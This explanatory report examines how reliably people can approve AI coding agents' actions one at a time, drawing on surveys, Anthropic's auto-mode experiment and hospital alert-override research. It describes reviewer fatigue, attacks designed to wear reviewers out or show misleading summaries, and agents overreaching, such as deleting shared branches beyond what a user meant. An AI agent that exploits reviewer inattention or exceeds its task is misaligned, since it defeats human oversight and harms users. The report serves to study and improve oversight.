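# How Many AI Agent Actions Can a Person Meaningfully Approve?

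## What is per-action approval, and what limits it?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Many agents pause before an action and show an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse it. In per-action approval, a person decides on each action separately. Approval while the agent runs is one of the most common safeguards in the industry. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026, and found this safeguard in 15 of the 21 systems. Users seem to want it too. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 60% of respondents block agents from making system changes without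 approval.

Per-action approval is only as reliable as the person's judgement of each action, and an agent can propose actions much faster than a person can judge them.

### One task, step by step

Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, ran in Manual mode by default for most users until August 2026. When a developer in this mode asks it to fix a failing login test, the agent first reads the test and the code around it. It does this without asking for approval because, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, a fixed list of safe tools covers those that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search.

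Next the model proposes a command, such as one that installs a missing package, by producing a structured request known as a tool call. The software around the model, which runs the commands, first compares the request with rules that the developer or the developer's employer has set. A deny rule blocks the command, an allow rule lets it through, and an ask rule forces a prompt. If no rule applies, the outcome depends on the mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network.

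A prompt appears, and the agent waits. The developer can allow the command once, allow it and stop being asked about similar commands, or refuse it. A newer option allows the command and also hands later decisions to a second model. If the developer allows the command, it runs, its output goes back to the model, and the model proposes the next action, first an edit to the login code, then a test run, then a commit. After a refusal, the agent typically looks for another route, but a refusal alone doesn't show how much the developer is rejecting. Someone who refuses to install a package may dislike that package or may want no new packages at all. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they recommend that tools let people refuse one action separately from a whole approach.

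In Claude Code, the developer usually sees the raw text of the command or, for a file edit, a "diff" that sets the old lines beside the new ones. Other products show less. Wang and colleagues describe default prompts in ChatGPT Actions and in Manus, a general-purpose agent, that amount to "Allow this action?" with no context. A few systems, such as Google's Gemini CLI, add an explanation of the risk. In everyday use, though, developers mostly see a single line of raw command text, which leaves a lot out.

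Most importantly, the approval prompt doesn't show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a short and familiar command that runs whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports the paper analyses, 105 involve a failure of user review. The user had switched prompts off in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31 (some reports count under both).

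A fuller description of the command would not always help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Reading a customer list can be fine, and so can posting a file to an outside website, but the two in sequence are a data leak. A reviewer who is shown only the second step has no reason to object.

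### Demand and supply

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the best public record of agent activity, with almost 18,000 real coding sessions and 2 million tool calls. That is about 111 tool calls per session, or nearly nine for each message the user typed. Many of these calls would never trigger an approval prompt, but more than 45% were shell commands, which Manual mode usually asks about. An average session therefore included at least 50 shell commands, in addition to any file edits. Some of those commands would only read things, and the developers had opted in to having their sessions logged, so they may not be typical. Only looser figures are available for the prompts themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions per developer per day, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes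 users who would otherwise face hundreds per session.

Running several agents at once multiplies the approval prompts, but most people do not yet work this way. In Stack Overflow's April 2026 data, 69% of respondents used a single agent, 17% used several specialised ones and 16% used several overlapping or coordinated ones. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, jellyfishresearch's analysis of a month of Claude Code telemetry, found that 84% of users never ran more than two sessions at once, 11.4% peaked at three and 4.7% at four or more. Even the heavy users spent over 80% of their active time with one agent. Both sources probably understate the present load. Agent use at work nearly doubled in the year before the Stack Overflow survey, and the telemetry misses subagents, the helper agents that a session can start on its own. Baumann and colleagues found at least one subagent in 48% of Claude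 Code sessions.

The supply side is approval bandwidth, the number of actions a person can meaningfully approve or refuse in a given time. An approval is meaningful if the person has the information, time and competence to refuse a harmful action, and would refuse it. The `setup.py` prompt gives too little information. Someone who cannot read shell syntax lacks the competence to judge a long one-line command. The last condition is separate because a developer can have everything needed to spot a bad command and still click "yes" out of habit.

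Per-action approval is limited by the reviewer's time. If a real decision takes 20 seconds, an assumed figure that is surely too low for an unfamiliar script, 200 prompts a day would take over an hour, spread across the day as interruptions. Because a single agent stops at each prompt, it slows to the reviewer's pace, and a user who wanted the agent for its speed has a reason to hurry. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of being faster. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that users must also pursue their own goals while granting permissions, checking the agent's accuracy, judging the safety of its steps and foreseeing the consequences.

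Many people don't read approval requests carefully. Among the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so people are likely less careful than they report. Others stop the prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people new to Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among people with about 750 sessions of experience.

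Adding prompts can therefore make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) imagines two reviewers, one who gets five requests and one who gets hundreds. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the second reviewer is clicking on reflex and lets through a malicious action hidden among the routine ones. The paper treats oversight partly as a problem of allocating limited attention, because every question uses up some of it.

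### What an approval rate can hide

To say how good a reviewer is takes more than one number. The approval rate is the share of all prompts that the reviewer approves. The catch rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that the reviewer refuses. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless, wanted actions that the reviewer refuses. The base rate is the share of harmful items among everything under review. (Engineers often report the false-negative rate, which is 100% minus the catch rate, and the false-positive rate, which roughly matches the false refusal rate.)

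Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are harmful (a base rate of 1%) and another 20 are harmless but unwanted, such as a request to edit the wrong file. The reviewer refuses 30 prompts and approves the other 970, an approval rate of 97%. Two reviewers could both have this approval rate while refusing very different prompts.

| | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who refuses 30 at random |
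|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions refused, of 10 | 10 | 0.3 on average |
| Unwanted actions refused, of 20 | 20 | 0.6 on average |
| Wanted actions refused, of 970 | 0 | 29.1 on average |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 3% |
| False refusal rate | 0% | 3% |

The random reviewer would miss all ten harmful actions about three-quarters of the time. The approval rate would not distinguish this reviewer from the perfect one.

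The example uses 97% because Anthropic reported that approval rate for Claude Code in August 2026, up from an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve actions by reflex. That may well be right, but the rate alone can't establish it, because careful users with a well-behaved agent would also approve nearly everything. The rise from 93% to 97% could likewise come from less careful users or from better agents. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which actions were harmful. One way is to plant harmful actions, as Anthropic did in a study with 1,053 paid testers.

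The base rate of harm in real use is also uncertain. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls by agents built on its models were irreversible, and its example, an email to a customer, is often just what the user wanted. This suggests that the share of tool calls that are harmful may be well under 1%. But rules filter out the safest actions before any prompt appears, so harmful actions should make up a larger share of prompts than of tool calls. *Oversight Has a Capacity* stresses a further difficulty: whether an action is too risky depends on context and on the user's tolerance for risk, so two competent people may label the same action differently.

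### Four ways for attention to fail

Writers on agents tend to put every lapse under the heading "approval fatigue". Psychology and human-factors research offer finer distinctions.

- Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence, as when the fiftieth identical dialog box barely registers.
- Alert fatigue is declining responsiveness among people who receive many alerts, most of them of little use.
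- Vigilance decrement is the fall in attention over a long watch for something that seldom happens.
- Automation bias is deference to a machine's suggestion, for instance approving a command because the agent's summary of it sounds sensible.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A redesigned dialog box might counter habituation for a while but do nothing for someone who has learned that the questions are rarely worth answering. Rest may restore a tired reviewer's attention without making them trust the agent's summaries any less. An attacker can also choose which weakness to exploit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out and attacks that show them harmless-looking summaries.

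### Designs that ask less often

Since attention is scarce, most products now try to spend less of it. The main designs in the survey by Wang and colleagues, with some regrouping, are these:

| Design | What still reaches a person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | Each action that could change something | Claude Code in Manual mode |
| Standing rules | Actions that no allow or never rule covers | "Always allow" in Claude Code |
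| Sandbox (a restricted environment) | Actions that would cross its boundary | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
| Risk tiers or risk screening | Actions that rules or a model rate as risky | Cursor, a code editor with an agent |
| Batched approval | A plan, a checkpoint or a finished set of changes | Devin, a coding agent |
| No approval | Nothing, or almost nothing | The "YOLO" mode of GitHub's Copilot CLI |

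Products often combine several of them. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose agents may edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking. The agents must always ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory, because such a write could change their own permission settings. They must also ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation of routine commands.

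Each way of reducing approval prompts has a drawback. Wang and colleagues cite an 84% cut in Claude Code's prompts from sandboxing, but a sandbox protects the user only if it has the right boundaries. Every click on "always allow" expands the agent's permissions, and the researchers found only two systems with any support for narrowing them again. They saw more promise in risk-adaptive screening, in which software estimates each action's risk and asks a person only about the dangerous ones. Their leading example is RTBAS, a research system that stopped every targeted attack in its tests while reducing usefulness by 2%. They wrote that no production system had adopted the approach.

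That remark was already overstated in April 2026, and it is no longer true. According to the survey's own appendix, Codex approximates the pattern by asking only at the sandbox boundary, and Cursor is among the systems that prompt above a risk threshold. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found a setting in Codex, off by default, that has a model do the review. They also found that the Claude chatbot approved an email draft by itself under a setting labelled "Needs approval". In August, Anthropic began making auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in the person's place, the default in Claude Code. Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

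The survey by Wang and colleagues also found no production use of "intent anchoring", which checks an agent's actions against what the user asked for. Auto mode's reviewer now does much the same by comparing each action with the user's messages.

Anthropic's auto mode still differs from the design Wang and colleagues had in mind, in which risky actions go to a human. When auto mode's reviewer blocks an action, the refusal normally goes back to the agent, which looks for a safer route or asks the user for permission. Manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

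## How often do people catch a harmful agent action?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, in the post that announced auto mode as the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study, using a special test environment so that their own code was never at risk. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

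Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

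The testers were worst at catching the harmful commands that auto mode missed, where a second opinion would have helped most. They refused only 5% of these (6 of 116), compared with about 15% of the harmful commands that auto mode blocked. If an objection from either reviewer had been enough to stop a command, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely above auto mode's own 89.0%.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed about the same.

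### How far to trust the 13.6%

With 1,053 testers, sampling error puts the catch rate between roughly 12% and 16%. The bigger problem is that each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that one person in seven catches nearly everything, or that everyone catches about one command in seven. Picking better reviewers would help an employer only in the first case.

The setting could have distorted the figure in either direction. Testers in a disposable environment have little to lose and might approve a command they would stop on their own machine, but people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. It is also unclear how skilled the testers were. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text but developers in a chart caption quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Experienced developers working on their own systems may well catch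 more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but even at three times that rate they would still approve most of them.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary prompts. If they refused 3% of them, the refusal rate in normal Claude Code use, then the 17% catch rate early in a session would show that some testers were telling dangerous commands from safe ones, but the 5% rate later on would be hardly better than refusing at random. If they refused 10%, even the overall catch rate of 13.6% would show very little ability to tell the two apart.

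The August post gives no false refusal rate for either reviewer in the experiment. This also matters for auto mode's result, since a reviewer that blocked everything would catch 100% of harmful actions. Auto mode clearly doesn't block everything. In a separate test that Anthropic published in March, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees, though that test used an earlier version of auto mode and different data.

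The decline within sessions is harder to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the length of sessions or the point at which the dangerous command appeared. If it did, the fall from 17% to 5% is good evidence that answering earlier prompts makes people judge later ones less carefully. Otherwise, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who click quickly and would have approved the command at any point. The late group can't have been very large either. Given the 13.6% average, and assuming that the refusal rate was no higher than 17% in any part of the session, at most about 300 testers met the command that late, and at most about 15 of them refused it. The fall probably reflects some fatigue or habituation, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

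Finally, Anthropic had a product to justify, and the post includes no protocol, list of commands or raw data, so outsiders can't check how obvious the danger was. The model's score also depends on how obvious the danger is. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, the March version of auto mode missed 17%. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate well above 17%, partly because auto mode did not check some file edits.

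Published criticism has mostly been about the model rather than the people. Willison accepts that constantly asking people for confirmation does not make them safe, but he points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with human testers.

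### Evidence from real use

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the rate was 97%, so users went from refusing about one prompt in 14 to about one in 33. Anthropic didn't explain in either post how it calculated the rate, so some of the change could come from a different mix of users or prompts.

When harmful prompts are rare, reviewers with very different catch rates can have nearly the same approval rate, so a company cannot tell them apart by approval rate alone. If one in 1,000 prompts is harmful, a perfect reviewer would refuse all 100 harmful prompts in a set of 100,000, while a reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate would refuse about 14. If each also refused 2,900 harmless prompts, their approval rates would be 97.0% and 97.1%.

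If people approved 97% of prompts and more than 3% of prompts were harmful, they must have approved some harmful actions. If 3% or fewer were harmful, they could have caught all, some or none of the harmful actions.

The rate also leaves out actions that nobody reviewed. According to the August post, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. People who dislike prompts therefore contribute fewer decisions to the rate, or none. The approval rate rose even though one would expect this to lower it, since the remaining prompts should be less routine and the people answering them more patient. Users still reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they don't approve every kind of dialog by reflex.

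Anthropic also had a model grade the severity of harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, which all came from accounts that had agreed to share data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means harm on the level of deleting rows from a production database.

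This is useful evidence that harmful actions get past manual approval in practice, but it is weak evidence about which reviewer is better, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, where serious harm is most likely, so manual sessions may have involved riskier work. The flagging could also have picked up milder sessions in one mode than in the other.

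### When people expect trouble

The closest comparison is a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk.

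Players did much better than Anthropic's testers, and some of the gap must come from who played. Many found the game through Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and some probably played more than once. But the players also knew that their job was to find threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. Each game lasted only about ten decisions, which left little time for habituation. Anthropic's testers thought they were doing a coding task and had no particular reason to expect an attack. Most likely, many people who can recognise a dangerous command miss it when they aren't looking for one.

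The game also recorded how often players blocked safe commands, which makes their performance look less impressive. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. The others who caught every threat did so partly by refusing many commands, and a developer who did that at work would soon turn the prompts off. At the other extreme, 7% of players approved everything, even though the game was about spotting threats.

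Careful review isn't always enough either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. In one case, the code ignored refunds when adding up a member's charges. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

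Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). They did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 cases, but they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40, and this produced evidence that exposed the defect in only 35. In five cases, participants had that evidence on their screens and didn't recognise it. When participants missed the defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

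This study tested code review, not approval before an action, and a billing error is not an attack. But the task was easier than answering an approval prompt in several ways, because participants could run the code, ask the agent questions and take as long as they liked. They averaged 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on those where they fixed it, which is longer than people spend on an approval prompt. Skill seemed to help, though the groups were small. The six self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success ranged from 8% to 75% by task, so the 39% average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

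Visible failures may make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second group contained just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, it is a problem for approval prompts, because a good agent produces long runs of harmless actions between the harmful ones. More encouragingly, the success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how they did. Agent users seldom get that kind of feedback, since a harmful action that does no immediate damage looks like any other.

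People may also defer to the agent without noticing it. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, asked 50 specialists in causal inference (statistical methods for working out what causes what) to analyse data with an agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they later justified their decisions. Because both options were defensible, the study doesn't measure how often people catch harmful actions. But an approval prompt often includes the agent's own case for the action, and a reviewer this easy to steer is a weaker check than they seem.

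Other experiments from 2026 mostly compare designs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested four approval interfaces on 80 people, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested three permission designs on 113.

### What developers say they do

Surveys can't measure how often people catch harmful actions, but they can help explain a low catch rate. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approve seven types of action without close review, from reading sensitive files to running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was 61% among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due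 to chance.

Developers who review code carefully may not review actions as carefully. They can return to code later because it stays in the project, but they have to predict what a command will do in the middle of other work, and the command may leave no trace in the code. Still, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven action types without close review, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

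The 61% sounds worse than it is because it includes, for example, a developer who reads every destructive command but approves web requests without close review. For individual types of action, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Some of this is sensible, since familiar, low-risk actions don't need much scrutiny. The sample was also far from random, as the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones.

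In the survey, 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both awareness and approval. The survey can't settle which came first, since people who approve freely may run into more incidents. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical or medical harm, also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven action types. Whatever the explanation, warning developers about the risks doesn't look like a promising way to raise the catch rate.

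Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and the researchers found no sign that these developers used more safeguards to compensate.

Part of the problem is that supervision is tiring. While 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Half of respondents agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to agree, but the correlation was weak (0.22) and causation could run in either direction.

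People use shortcuts when they get more requests than they can study. Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners what makes them look more closely, and 76.6% named requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, while 63.6% named requests they hadn't expected. Many read selectively, with 31.8% checking which file a request names and 25.2% focusing on the command or title. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and more than 80% were more willing to grant access when the agent worked in an isolated environment or when its access had clear limits. Most said they would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrator rights (56.1%).

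Interviewees described dropping the same rules under pressure. One was careful about permissions at first, but found the requests so alike that "I stopped caring". Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, planned to read nothing and test the result afterwards. The survey answers are somewhat inconsistent, since 70.1% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully.

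These shortcuts are reasonable, and a person who applied them should stop most blatantly dangerous commands. Few of Anthropic's testers did, which suggests that people often don't apply them, though the testers and the survey respondents were different people in different situations. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 67.3% are less likely to allow a request that doesn't match the task. That check is little help against overreach, an agent action that goes beyond what the task required but still looks connected to it. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Someone who checked only whether the command fitted the task could easily have approved it.

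## What does clinical alert research show?

Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for more than two decades. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, software compares the order with the patient's record and a set of rules, and a match produces a prescribing alert. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, describe a system with about 5,000 rules on drug interactions, used by primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Suppose a doctor prescribed sildenafil to a patient already taking tamsulosin, a pair that can make blood pressure drop sharply. A window would open with a description of the danger and often a suggested course of action. The doctor could cancel the order, or proceed by picking a reason such as "will monitor as recommended" from a short list. (Only interactions likely to cause serious injury got this treatment.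 The software refused life-threatening pairs and showed milder warnings without interrupting.)

An override is a clinician's decision to proceed despite an alert, so it corresponds to clicking "allow" on an approval prompt. Both the alert and the prompt interrupt a task until the professional decides whether to go ahead, and going ahead is usually the fastest way back to work.

### How often clinicians override alerts

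*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. More recent figures are mostly near the top of that range. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (Schneider, Punjani et al., 2026) counted 850,672 medication alerts at a Canadian hospital in 2023, and staff overrode 98% of them. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of drug interaction alerts in 2020.

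Override rates may have risen over time, but there is little evidence. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) cites two studies that followed allergy alerts over time. The override rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013 at two large academic centres, and from 68.6% in 2001 to 81.2% in 2006 in a much smaller sample. Figures from different hospitals can't be combined to show a trend, because each hospital chooses which alerts to show.

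Some hospitals do better. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) examines an emergency department in Seoul where alerts appeared as a line of text in the order form instead of a pop-up. Doctors there overrode 64% of 102,887 alerts. They overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill, which suggests they were not overriding alerts entirely by reflex.

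### Are overrides mistakes?

Doctors often have good reason to override an alert. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors and pharmacists checked patients' charts and judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. When an alert warns of a drug interaction, for example, the doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs together for years, or may already plan to lower the dose.

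That range is wide partly because researchers define "appropriate" differently. Two studies in the review share several authors and cover outpatient prescribing over the same three years, but one found that 12% of overrides of interaction alerts were appropriate, while the other, by Slight and colleagues, found that 68.2% were.

Slight and colleagues' figure comes from eight randomly chosen overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so it may not apply to the average doctor. The researchers also checked patients' charts. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the doctor had promised to monitor the patient, but the charts showed monitoring in only 43. Across all types of reason, the charts supported the doctor's choice in 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides, which is 43% of the 496 overrides sampled. A reason picked from a menu is therefore weak evidence that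 someone thought about the alert or will do what they said.

Other data suggest that many overrides are reasonable. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them, but pharmacists made a recommendation in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. One combination of blood thinners accounted for half of the alerts. The software also checked for interactions over too long a period and did not account for relevant test results, so many of its warnings were false alarms.

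Still, some overrides do harm. Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, and although only five looked at adverse drug events, all five linked inappropriate overrides to an increase in those events.

These studies don't report a catch rate, because researchers audit the alerts that clinicians overrode and seldom the ones they followed. But the figures set an upper limit. At one academic medical centre in the review by Poly and colleagues, clinicians overrode 96.2% of alerts, and auditors judged 84.5% of the overrides appropriate. Out of 1,000 alerts, clinicians followed 38 and wrongly overrode about 149. Even if all 38 were warranted, they followed at most about 20% of the warranted alerts. The same calculation for dose alerts in an intensive care unit, with 93% overridden and 88.8% of overrides appropriate, gives at most about 40%. Most overrides can therefore be appropriate even when clinicians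 override most of the warranted alerts. An inappropriate override doesn't necessarily harm the patient, so these limits aren't directly comparable with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers.

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate, and only one had a working definition of alert fatigue, which was simply the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues argue that a high override rate indicates fatigue only if it is similarly high for every type of alert. If clinicians wrongly override mainly one type, they may be misjudging that danger, and clearer wording might help more than fewer alerts. They propose measuring fatigue instead as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. The fall from 17% to 5% over a session in Anthropic's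 experiment is closer to that measure than any approval rate is.

### Too many alerts, or the same ones too often?

Alert fatigue has at least two possible causes. One is overload, in which people get more alerts than they can sort through, many of them uninformative. Another is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert because they have seen it so often, much as in habituation. A hospital should cut useless alerts if the problem is overload, and retire old alerts or change how they look if the problem is desensitisation.

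*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) looked for both causes in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records covered January 2010 to June 2013 and included about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. To test for overload, the researchers compared clinicians' acceptance rates with how many patients they saw, how ill those patients were, how many alerts arrived per visit, and how many alerts repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. To test for desensitisation, they tracked six new reminders to see whether acceptance fell after the first months.

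Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely with each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. These are relative changes, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. The number of patients and visits made no detectable difference. Acceptance of the new reminders didn't decline, except for a flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients who came in late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Clinicians accepted less than 1% of drug alerts, so any pattern would have been hard to detect.

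This favours overload, but not decisively. The study compared clinicians with one another, and an ignored reminder may well reappear at the patient's next visit, so low acceptance could cause repeats as well as result from them. The test of desensitisation was also weak, because the six new reminders went to people who already received thousands a year. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

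The clearest finding is that once clinicians had overridden a drug alert for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of its later appearances. The repeated alerts therefore took up clinicians' attention and added almost no protection. If agent users behave similarly, the number of prompts within a task, and how many of them repeat a request the user has already allowed, may matter more than how many tasks a person handles in a day.

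### How long clinicians look at an alert

A clinician who closes an alert too quickly to have read it can't have judged it. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) timed 1.2 million pop-ups at Duke University's hospitals and clinics and found that clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts in under three seconds. *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues) timed students in a simulated prescribing system and also cites measurements from a children's hospital. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* covers non-interrupting messages, which doctors open when they choose.

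| Type of alert | Median time on screen |
|---|---|
| Inpatient pop-ups (Elias and colleagues) | 2.4 seconds |
| Outpatient pop-ups (Elias and colleagues) | 3.6 seconds |
| Inpatient pop-ups about patient safety (Elias and colleagues) | 5.2 seconds |
| Inpatient pop-ups that require a typed or menu answer (Elias and colleagues) | 7.1 seconds |
| Alerts at a children's hospital (cited by Baysari and colleagues) | 8 seconds |
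| Students who had seen many alerts (Baysari and colleagues) | 10.2 seconds |
| Students who had seen few alerts (Baysari and colleagues) | 15.6 seconds |
| Messages opened by choice, when the doctor did not go on to the patient's record (*Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*) | 15 seconds |

Most of the pop-ups in the Duke study concerned missing data, paperwork or forgotten tasks, and the researchers had to leave out drug-interaction alerts, so the short times are less alarming than they look. The median clinician saw only 12 pop-ups a month and spent less than a minute a month on them, so lack of time can't explain the haste. Elias and colleagues suspect that the interruptions themselves, usually over something unimportant, wear people down. They also found that doctors kept a new alert about high blood pressure open for a median of 10 seconds in its first two months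 and 6 seconds from the third month on.

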